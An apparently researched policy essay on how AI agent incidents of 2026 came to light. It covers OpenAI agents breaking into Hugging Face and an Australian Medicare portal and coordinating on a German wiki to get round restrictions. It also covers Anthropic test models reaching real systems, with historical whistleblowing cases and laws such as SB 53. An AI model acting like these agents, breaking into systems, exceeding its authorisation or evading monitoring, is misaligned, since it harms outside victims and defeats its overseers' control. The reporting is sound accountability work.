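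People now send in roughly 100,000 reports a year and have sent more than two million since 1976. NASA says it has never revealed the identity of anyone whose report qualified for confidentiality. The volume is good evidence that aviation workers trust the system. The evidence that it prevents crashes is weaker and consists mainly of individual fixes, such as corrected charts, clearer runway markings and rewritten procedures. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and collision warnings also improved over that period, so nobody can tell how much of the safety gain is due to the reports.

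The reports cannot show how common a danger is, because reporting is voluntary and the promise of immunity encourages people to report some kinds of mistake more than others. The system also works better for honest errors than for deliberate concealment, since a pilot who misreads a chart gains by reporting it and a manager hiding a test result does not. A mechanic could report that manager, but NASA does not investigate companies or order them to change.

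NASA collects pilots' safety reports but has no power over what happens next, and that can be fatal. Pilots had reported close calls with helicopters near Reagan National Airport in Washington, and anyone could read their reports. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided there, killing 67 people.

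## Who has found AI companies' failures so far

Decades before any frontier AI company existed, academics warned that people might lose control of machines. The British mathematician Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that machines would probably outstrip human thinking and at some stage take control. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Science* that a machine might act too fast for people to stop it, so they had to be sure its goal was the one they really wanted. In a reply that autumn, Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose draughts-playing program Wiener had discussed, argued that a machine has no intentions except those of its programmers.

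Turing and Wiener predicted a harm that nobody could yet observe, as William Mansfield Clark did with leaded gasoline. By 2016 OpenAI's researchers had seen a harmless version of Wiener's problem. A program they had trained on a boat-racing game kept circling to hit the same targets for points and never finished the race. OpenAI still uses this example in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In 2026 AI agents, models that use computers to carry out tasks by themselves, began breaking into other people's systems to complete their tasks.

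### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had switched off some safeguards and tried to keep the agents off the internet. Agents that could not solve their tasks got online anyway and looked for answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the company's servers.

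Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged it, and the company cut off the attackers on 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Three days later, the company said publicly in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that AI agents had carried out the attack but that it did not know whose model they used.

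Hugging Face had trouble investigating the attack on its systems, despite its staff's expertise. When the staff asked leading commercial models to analyse the attack, safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, to work through more than 17,000 recorded events.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were attacking the company's internal systems. On 20 July they found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility the next day, but it had taken more than a week to notice what its agents were doing.

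Staff had seen warning signs much earlier. In its technical report, OpenAI describes three:

- Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents in a shared software store, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June an alert led staff to agents that were using the store as a message board and a route into the network. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.
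- On 5 July staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the store. They repaired it, and testing resumed on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

The leaders handling the July problem did not know about the message board or understand its importance. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The failure resembles the one before the 1974 air crash near Washington, when United's warning never reached TWA, except that everyone involved at OpenAI worked for the same company.

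Outsiders could examine only part of what happened. OpenAI invited researchers from two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. METR (2026), which took no payment, said the review dealt mostly with 7 to 13 July and excluded both the earlier incidents and OpenAI's own investigation. The reviewers were therefore not asked to find out why the May observations did not reach the right people. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the reviewers also had only a few days in OpenAI's offices. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access, which makes it harder for them to criticise the company. Academics who relied on Merck or the motor industry for data or money faced a similar problem.

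### The German wiki

The moderator of DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers, was the first person known to have noticed OpenAI's agents there. Agents working on timed tests began posting on the site on 24 May, according to *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026). They used the pages to exchange answers and advice on getting round OpenAI's restrictions.

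On 2 June the moderator saw what looked like spam and began deleting it. Business Today (2026) reports that the moderator spent tens of hours on this, working every evening for six weeks. On the busiest days the agents created about 400 pages and the moderator deleted about 100. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* claims that nobody noticed until late August, which overlooks these deletions. But the moderator apparently did not know who was responsible, so the deletions do not count as the first alarm.

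The agents stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst of edits in early July. Outside researchers later found that the activity had ended abruptly after visits to the wiki from web addresses linked to OpenAI. They inferred that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down, which would mean somebody at OpenAI knew by late June.

Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and her colleagues gave the first public warning. After the Hugging Face attack, they searched the web for other unauthorised agents, found the wiki in late August and published their report on 4 September. About half of the accounts had names such as "OpenAIResearcher", and much of the traffic came from a Microsoft cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses.

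On the same day, Reuters published *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, by Seetharaman and Satter. Two people familiar with the matter told the reporters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet. Four people said that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen the company's investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Willison, a software developer, called this denial "quite narrow". He also doubted that a cover-up would have made sense, because the evidence was on dozens of public websites.

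OpenAI confirmed the incident after the Reuters report but did not say when it had learned of it. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had considered the activity on the wiki similar to misbehaviour it had already described publicly, and that AI companies had no clear standard for reporting such cases. The second point is fair, since much of what the agents did looked more like spam than a security breach. But a general description of agents misusing the internet would not have let the moderator identify who was filling the wiki with messages.

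Other people then joined the search. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, began looking within hours of the report, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Nolan's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026) reports that within five days researchers had found traces of the agents on at least 12 more sites. Two members of Congress had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer.

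### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI itself discovered, almost two months later, that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages released in the Australian parliament. On 19 June the agent, which was researching medical spending, failed to get unpublished data from one public body. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

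OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after searching the records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company told Services Australia about four weeks later, on 10 September, by emailing an address meant for tips from the public. Staff there read the message almost 36 hours after it arrived and did not confirm the weakness until 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email. The Australian government was also slow, although its delay was much shorter than OpenAI's.

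Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 24 September and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long". ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) dates the break-in to 18 July, but the released documents put it in June. June also fits the Associated Press's statement, carried in Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), that OpenAI waited nearly three months.

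The harm seems to have been small. The government said the agent had seen no personal information, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the data "not particularly sensitive". Australia's security agencies had not noticed the intrusion, and the government asked an inquiry to find out why. As with Vioxx, the company had the best evidence, and the break-in might never have been discovered if OpenAI had not searched its own records.

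### Anthropic's four cases and the British testers

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. That September, it explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt to hide their actions.

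The first of these disclosures came nine days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that OpenAI's public embarrassment led another company to check its own tests. Meta later reported a similar case.

British government testers reported an incident that was not among Anthropic's four. They are outsiders, but unlike DseWiki's moderator, they can work directly with a company's models.

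### Who noticed and who told the public

Different observers first noticed the harm in the three OpenAI cases. The last column shows the number of days from the start of the harm until the public could connect it to OpenAI.

| Case | Harm began | First known to notice | Who told the public | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July | 10 |
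| German wiki | 24 May | The moderator, on 2 June | Outside researchers and Reuters, on 4 September | 103 |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | Australia's prime minister, on 24 September | 97 |

Victims were the first to notice two of the three harms, because the agents left traces on their systems. Neither could identify the culprit alone. Hugging Face learned who had attacked it when it compared evidence with OpenAI, and the activity on the moderator's wiki became a public issue only when researchers recognised it as the work of AI agents.

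Victims were most often the first to find a failure, partly because the table starts with the harm rather than the first sign of danger. Starting with the first sign would change the answer for Hugging Face, because an OpenAI team saw agents getting online without permission more than six weeks before the break-in. In the Medicare case, the company had the evidence from the first day but did not look at it until August.

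In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) and two other advocates for AI whistleblowers argue that OpenAI's record shows why the public cannot rely on voluntary disclosure. The wiki supports this argument well, but the Hugging Face case supports it less, because OpenAI came forward a day after it found the connection. Stricter disclosure rules would have helped little there unless they had also made the company look harder for problems. The article also criticises OpenAI for firing three safety researchers, who deny its claim that they mishandled sensitive information.

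### Two employees' emails

Two employees had warned OpenAI's top executives by email months before the agents escaped, *The New York Times* reported on 29 September 2026. Business Standard also ran the account, as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The employees worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

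OpenAI responded that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on problems people report, according to an AI-written summary in The Straits Times' reprint of the story (2026).

The newspaper's reporters saw the messages, so there is good evidence that the employees gave a warning. The claim that nothing changed afterwards rests on what the anonymous employees said. In the emails, as reported, the employees pointed out a gap in monitoring, much as DuPont's engineers had criticised safety at Bayway, but they did not predict an attack on another company.

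OpenAI's findings support the two employees. The company concluded in its technical report that the guardrails it uses for released products, which were not in place during the tests, would have identified the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. After the attack, it promised to use much more computing power to monitor its models' reasoning, which is close to what the employees had wanted.

If the emails were sent before late May, they are the earliest known alarm about these failures, and insiders raised it privately. The published account doesn't give their exact date, so the team that saw the message board may have noticed a problem first. Either way, people inside OpenAI knew of the danger before Hugging Face did.

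Some outsiders also said that OpenAI disregarded their reports at first. These independent security researchers told the *Times* that they had found flaws that let them read employees' internal messages and could have exposed users' chats.

### Staff who spoke publicly

Jacob Coxon, a British researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, published his reasons for leaving Anthropic in early September 2026. He warned that AI could cause human extinction. On 5 October he told the New York City Council that companies did not know how to stop AI systems from pursuing goals their developers had not set. "Companies are being extremely reckless given the stakes," he said, as quoted in the Jamaica Observer's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026).

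David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced his resignation in *The Atlantic* in early October. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that this no longer works as AI becomes more capable. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where layers of backup stop one person's mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI responded that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

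Neither man was the first to reveal any of the 2026 incidents. Both spoke out after the Hugging Face attack, and Robinson used it as evidence. Outsiders already knew about the danger when Robinson, like Jeffrey Wigand on tobacco, told the public how a company behaved. His description of staff hurrying from one launch to the next fits the answer the two employees received.

In November Axios reported that AI researchers and executives disagreed about how fast to proceed. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* summarises the report, which drew on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. The people interviewed worried most about internal models, which are usually more capable than the public versions. Some experts thought people could keep control of much stronger systems, while others wanted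 to pause training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would not speed up training until it was confident it could do so safely.

The interviews show that the fear extends beyond a few people who resigned, but they can't establish how common it is, because worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter.

### Observed failures and forecasts

Staff warnings often combine three kinds of claim, which need different evidence:

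| Claim | Example | Current evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents have already caused harm | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Records from both companies |
| A weakness could lead to more harm | Models behave differently when they recognise a test | Researchers' observations |
| AI could cause a catastrophe | AI could destroy humanity within ten years | Reasoning and expert judgement |

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, made the third kind of claim in September when he wrote that there was a real chance of AI destroying humanity within a decade. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, made the second kind that month, saying that models were getting better at noticing when people were watching them. If he is right, tests may make a model look safer than it is, and both the company's staff and outside testers could miss a danger.

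The 2026 incidents give some support to the reasoning behind the forecasts. Wiener feared that a machine would pursue its goal in ways its makers did not want, and OpenAI's agents did that. One agent wrote in its reasoning that using Hugging Face's systems was "arguably unauthorized", then carried on. But the known damage was limited to some private data, the cost of repairs and many hours of a moderator's time, and the incidents don't establish how likely extinction is.

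The CFC forecast was easier to check because balloon measurements could soon test part of it. Nobody has a comparable measurement for the claim that AI will permanently escape human control. Waiting to see whether that happens would be a poor test, since people could not correct the mistake afterwards.

### Why nobody can count the incidents

The number of known AI incidents depends on how hard companies search and how much they publish. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by examining records that no outsider could see. In late August, its technical report also revealed that agents had used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials in May. OpenAI found no evidence connecting those episodes to the July attack.

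A simple count of published cases can be very misleading. Suppose two companies' agents each break into 20 outside systems. The first company searches all its records and publishes all 20 cases. The second searches a quarter of its records, finds five cases and publishes only the two in which the victim complained. The first company would look ten times as dangerous, although the true numbers are equal. A company that starts searching more carefully will also seem to get worse.

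Lists compiled by outsiders have the same gaps. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, and METR adds more as it finds them. The AI Incident Database's entry on the Hugging Face attack is based on 12 published reports, so the database could not have listed the attack if no one had published a report.

Lists can also count one incident several times. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise news stories, and it has at least three entries on the German wiki. The agents began posting there in May 2026, but *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) says the activity started in May 2023, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) puts it in spring 2024. A third entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized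 Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), combines the wiki activity with the Hugging Face attack.

Dangers that insiders catch before release may never appear on such a list. Constantin reports that OpenAI shelved a planned launch of its Astra model around the beginning of October because it had failed the company's own safety tests. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens, or how often a company launches a model despite similar results.

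## Reporting channels at AI companies, tested on the past cases

When an AI company finds a danger before it releases a model, outsiders learn of it only if the company or an employee tells them. Since 2024, companies and legislators have created several channels for employees to report such dangers. We can roughly judge these channels by asking what they would have done for the people who knew about the dangers of lead, nicotine or Vioxx.

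### The exit agreements of 2024

In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign contracts barring them from ever criticising the company, even using public facts. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. OpenAI quickly apologised and promised not to enforce the terms, as Bullock and Arnold recount in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025).

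A few weeks later, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about serious risks from AI. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. In July insiders complained that OpenAI's agreements seemed to require staff to ask permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI denied that it had ever tried to stop such reports, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

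Confidentiality agreements had already silenced people in the tobacco industry. Victor DeNoble could testify about nicotine only after Philip Morris released him from his. American courts sometimes refuse to enforce such agreements against genuine whistleblowers, but an employee cannot count on that in advance, as the legal research group LawAI explains in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. The threat of a lawsuit may be enough to keep someone quiet.

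Trade secret law restricts employees too. Since 2016 federal law has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report a suspected violation of the law. An employee who thinks a model is dangerous but legal doesn't get this immunity.

### What companies have published

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, before any other major AI company. Transformer found it short on detail about how OpenAI would protect people who used it. Reports go to the company's legal team, which would also defend OpenAI in any dispute that followed. Most staff can be dismissed at any time and could then lose large future payouts.

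Anthropic was about to publish its own policy in December 2025. Alphabet and Meta did not answer Transformer's questions about whether they would do the same.

Employees can learn from a published policy where to take a concern, but not whether anyone will act on it. Karl Koch, founder of the campaign group AI Whistleblowing Initiative (AIWI), wants companies to publish how often staff use their channels and what happens to each report. Without this information, outsiders cannot distinguish a company with few problems from one whose staff are afraid to report them. OpenAI had not committed to publishing it by December 2025. Koch said one AI company had responded to his group's campaign with a cease-and-desist letter, but he did not name the company.

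AIWI has also collected case studies of whistleblowers at AI and technology companies. In four of its six named cases, the employee reported internally first and then went outside the company. One was Shane Jones of Microsoft, who warned that an image generator produced violent and harmful pictures. Microsoft changed the product, and Jones was still working there when AIWI last updated its list in March 2026. AIWI supports whistleblowers, did not ask the companies for their side, and could include only cases that had become public. Its list therefore shows that internal reports sometimes fail, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

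### Whom California's SB 53 protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025. It was the first US state law with protections specifically for AI whistleblowers. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, has the full text under the title *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

The law applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have trained such a model, and only OpenAI also had enough revenue to face the extra duties, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The law does not require companies to publish how much computing they used, so employees elsewhere may not know whether it protects them.

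Protection also depends on a person's job and on what they report:

| Report | Employees responsible for safety incidents | Other employees | Contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company has broken a law, including SB 53 | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| The company's work poses a catastrophic risk but breaks no law | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| Anonymous report inside a large company | Guaranteed | Probably, for violations of law | Not guaranteed |

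SB 53 defines a "covered employee" as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", but it is not yet clear exactly who that includes. LawAI thinks it could mean anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team, and that a court may have to decide. One advantage of restricting the group is that these employees are likely to make well-informed reports. But AI companies often use contractors to test their models for dangers, and those contractors would have to persuade a court that they were really employees.

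### Which dangers count, and who can receive a report

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
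- by carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, while New York's general whistleblower law covers serious danger to even one person. A cyberattack that a person tells a model to carry out would not qualify either, however large. The threshold could also discourage employees with good reason to worry, since they can hardly calculate from an early sign of danger how many people it might kill.

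A covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators. California also runs a whistleblower hotline. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, officials must keep the caller's identity confidential during their initial review of a call.

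Each large company must provide an internal process that covered employees can use anonymously. It must give anyone who makes a report monthly updates on the investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. These rules address two weaknesses in the British advice-line cases, where managers often did nothing and the line manager was usually the first to hear the concern.

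Employees can use the internal process if they report in good faith, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause". Someone could therefore report honestly, lose their anonymity and then have no claim for retaliation because a court found their belief unreasonable.

If an employee sues and shows that the report probably contributed to their punishment, the burden shifts to the company, which must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. The state can fine a company no more than $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53, so a damages claim is a more serious threat to a large company than the fine.

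In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) still credits the law with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell staff about their rights.

### New York, Europe and Congress

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to disclose a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, as Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write detailed rules. Both companies and members of the public will be able to report incidents, according to the publisher IRMI, but the public will not be able to sue under the act.

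Legislators removed whistleblower protections and third-party audits from the final version of New York's AI safety law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. AI workers in New York can still rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects contractors and covers reports of danger to the public even when the employer has broken no law.

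The European Union's 2019 Whistleblowing Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law. According to Transformer, the EU's AI Act adds specific protections for people who work with AI companies, and the EU opened a secure online tool for their reports in November 2025. Such protection becomes more useful as laws place more safety duties on companies, because employees are then more likely to have a breach to report.

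A bipartisan group of US senators introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. It would also cover reports of security weaknesses that could let a foreign country steal a model. No contract could waive these rights. The bill has no 50-death threshold, but it would not protect disclosures to the press, and Bullock and Arnold think it would probably not protect reports of highly speculative dangers.

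Whistleblower protections appeared again in the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 House draft that took text from several bipartisan bills, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also lists incident reports and independent verification among its proposals. The draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

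Federal action had not overridden the state laws by the end of November 2026. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules implicitly override some of them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that neither the order nor the proposed statement is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that only Congress could override these laws.

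Congress may still override SB 53. The main bill, the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, called for states to keep any rules stronger than the federal ones. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

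In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. One of its four commitments was for companies to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but they had no legal force. Earlier that month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" was a great idea.

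Two days after Brockman signed, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Koch and his co-authors quote a company statement saying that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

The three denied wrongdoing in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni. They gave a separate explanation for each person:

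- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside group that studied the Hugging Face attack. He said he had tried to follow company policy, which OpenAI was still developing during the investigation.
- Balesni was negotiating an agreement between AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable to people. He said that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
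- Wang had permission to read an executive's email for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to end her access, but it had failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes.

They also denied giving the news site The Information details about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. Balesni and Korbak both worked on keeping models monitorable, and the three said the article had damaged that work.

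Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Koch and his co-authors wrote that OpenAI had repeated its accusation without further evidence. The researchers' account is detailed, but they were defending their own conduct, and OpenAI may have been unable to answer them without disclosing confidential material.

Whistleblower law might not help the three even if everything they wrote is true. They described normal work with outside experts and did not claim to have reported a danger to a manager or a government office. Under SB 53, a conversation with METR is not a protected disclosure. They asked OpenAI to set clear rules for working with outside safety groups and to keep its promise to place auditors inside the company. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. If so, one unexplained dismissal could reduce reporting overall, even if a written policy encourages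 it.

### What insiders could have reported

SB 53's rules offer a standard for judging the older cases, although the law does not cover dangers from gasoline or painkillers. A reporting channel could have helped only if an insider knew about the harm and the recipient of the report did not. The table shows who had the information.

| Harm | Someone inside knew | Company leaders knew | What the government lacked |
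|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline: poisoned workers | By 1922 | By 1924 | Conditions inside the plants |
| Cigarettes: lung cancer | By 1953 | Unclear at first | Little, since the main studies were public |
| Cigarettes: addiction | By 1962 | By 1963 | The Geneva research on nicotine |
| CFCs: ozone loss | No known case before June 1974 | No known case before June 1974 | The theory itself, which nobody had published |
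| Vioxx: heart attacks | Suspected in 1996 | By March 2000 | An analysis of deaths in the Alzheimer's trials |
| Social media: harm to teenagers | By 2019 | By 2021 | The companies' surveys and experiments |

A hotline at DuPont in 1973 would have received no reports about ozone, because no employee is known to have seen the danger. Reporting channels at AI companies likewise cannot reveal dangers that staff have not recognised.

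Reporting the VIGOR trial results through an internal channel at Merck would have given its leaders no new information. Telling the FDA would also have added little, because the agency had the full results. A report about the deaths in the Alzheimer's trials could have been valuable, since Merck had analyzed those deaths more than three years before it withdrew the drug. The FDA might still have responded slowly, as it did with the VIGOR results.

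Of the past cases, nicotine most strongly supports reporting to the government. If an employee had sent the Geneva research to the Surgeon General's committee in July 1963, the committee would have had new evidence six months before it published its report. Its definition of addiction might still have led it to the same conclusion.

In the case of leaded gasoline, DuPont's engineers saw the poor precautions at Bayway only about a month before five men died there, which left little time for a report to prevent the deaths. New Jersey's quick ban after the deaths suggests that state officials would have acted on a report. A report was less likely to prevent the slow poisoning of the public, because the Public Health Service already had William Mansfield Clark's warning but had no power to stop sales.

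Arturo Béjar emailed Meta's top executives directly about Instagram, so he did not need a better internal channel to reach them. Frances Haugen went outside the company, and state investigations followed. In Myanmar, activists had already warned Facebook, but the company had too few staff to read the posts and respond, and a reporting channel for employees would not have fixed that shortage.

### Would the law have protected them?

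None of the five products would have met SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, even without its three AI-specific conditions. Cigarettes killed millions of people and Vioxx injured thousands, but the victims became ill separately, and the law counts only harm from a single incident. Bayway was a sudden disaster, but it killed five people, too few to qualify. California's legislators were writing about catastrophes and may reasonably have left slow harms to other laws, but AI could cause slow harm too. LawAI gives the example of a model that could cause hundreds of deaths through separate channels and at different times, which might not count as one incident.

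The federal bill's "substantial and specific danger" standard would fit the past cases better, and would probably have covered the conditions at Bayway and the Alzheimer's analysis. Coverage of the 1996 Merck memo is less certain, because its author was predicting that Vioxx would compare badly with older painkillers, and a court might have called that speculative.

California's job categories would have excluded several of the people who supplied important evidence. Béjar was a consultant when he ran his survey of Instagram users. Haugen worked on election misinformation and was not responsible for teenagers' safety. Merrell Williams, who copied the tobacco papers, worked for a law firm. An outside institute did the Geneva research for British American Tobacco. People often discover dangers through work that has little to do with safety, which is a good reason to protect everyone with access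 to the evidence.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements fits the tobacco case better. The law forbids frontier AI companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and any employee can report a violation. In 1957 George Weissman, a vice-president of Philip Morris, denied that any conclusive evidence linked cigarettes to lung cancer. If a similar ban had covered all safety claims then, a chemist at the company could have reported that statement. He would have had to prove only that the company was misleading the public, not how many people smoking killed. The company could have defended itself by showing that it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds, but this would have become harder as the evidence accumulated.

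### Better internal channels

Supporters of internal channels argue that reporting inside the company is the quickest way to fix a problem and the safest way to handle secrets. The people who receive the report can stop a test the same day, and nobody has to send technical details outside the company. Koch says good systems detect risks early and keep small problems from becoming crises.

The 2026 failures at OpenAI provide some support, because the leaders who dealt with the July problem did not know what other staff had seen in May. SB 53's quarterly reports to directors could help with such a failure, but they may come too late when a test goes wrong within days.

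Internal channels would have done little in the five older cases, because company leaders usually knew about the danger or had no one inside to tell them. But the strongest argument for such channels may be successes that nobody outside the company hears about.

The main drawback of internal reporting channels is that they give the company control over the warning and often reveal who made it. An anonymous report about a project with six staff has only six likely authors. AIWI's summary of press reports describes a tool that OpenAI built to find out which employees had seen leaked information. A company could use the same kind of tool to identify someone who used its hotline. Pilots report to NASA because it cannot punish them, whereas under OpenAI's policy, reports go to lawyers who work for the company.

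### Reports to a government office

A government office can help when company leaders already know about a danger and choose to accept it. LawAI recommends a dedicated hotline or office so that employees know where to go and their information reaches people who understand it. Beri and Baker studied their 30 whistleblowers with such an office in mind. The Securities and Exchange Commission's programme shows that people will use one. From 2012 to mid-2025, it awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers.

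An office that receives warnings also needs the power to act on them. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear authority to make them change anything, according to LawAI. The attorney general, who receives employees' reports, has no clear mandate to intervene unless a company has broken the law. Clark's warning about leaded gasoline reached a government agency that also lacked clear authority to act.

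California's SB 53 also exempts these reports from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the attorney general must give the legislature and governor a yearly summary without names. An employee's report therefore remains a private warning unless officials decide to act on it or tell others.

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A report might explain how to make a model help with a biological weapon, and an office that collected such reports would attract spies. LawAI also warns that a law protecting every disclosure would let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring the rival's staff. Protecting only confidential reports to officials reduces both risks, but the public then has to trust officials to respond.

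### Compulsory incident reports

If the law requires companies to report incidents, a warning no longer depends on one employee's courage. Officials can compare reports from several companies and notice a pattern that no single company could see. If a company fails to report an incident, an employee can report that failure as a violation of the law, without having to show that the incident could kill 50 people.

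SB 53 requires companies to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large companies must also regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries are useful because the 2026 break-ins happened during internal work, before any public release.

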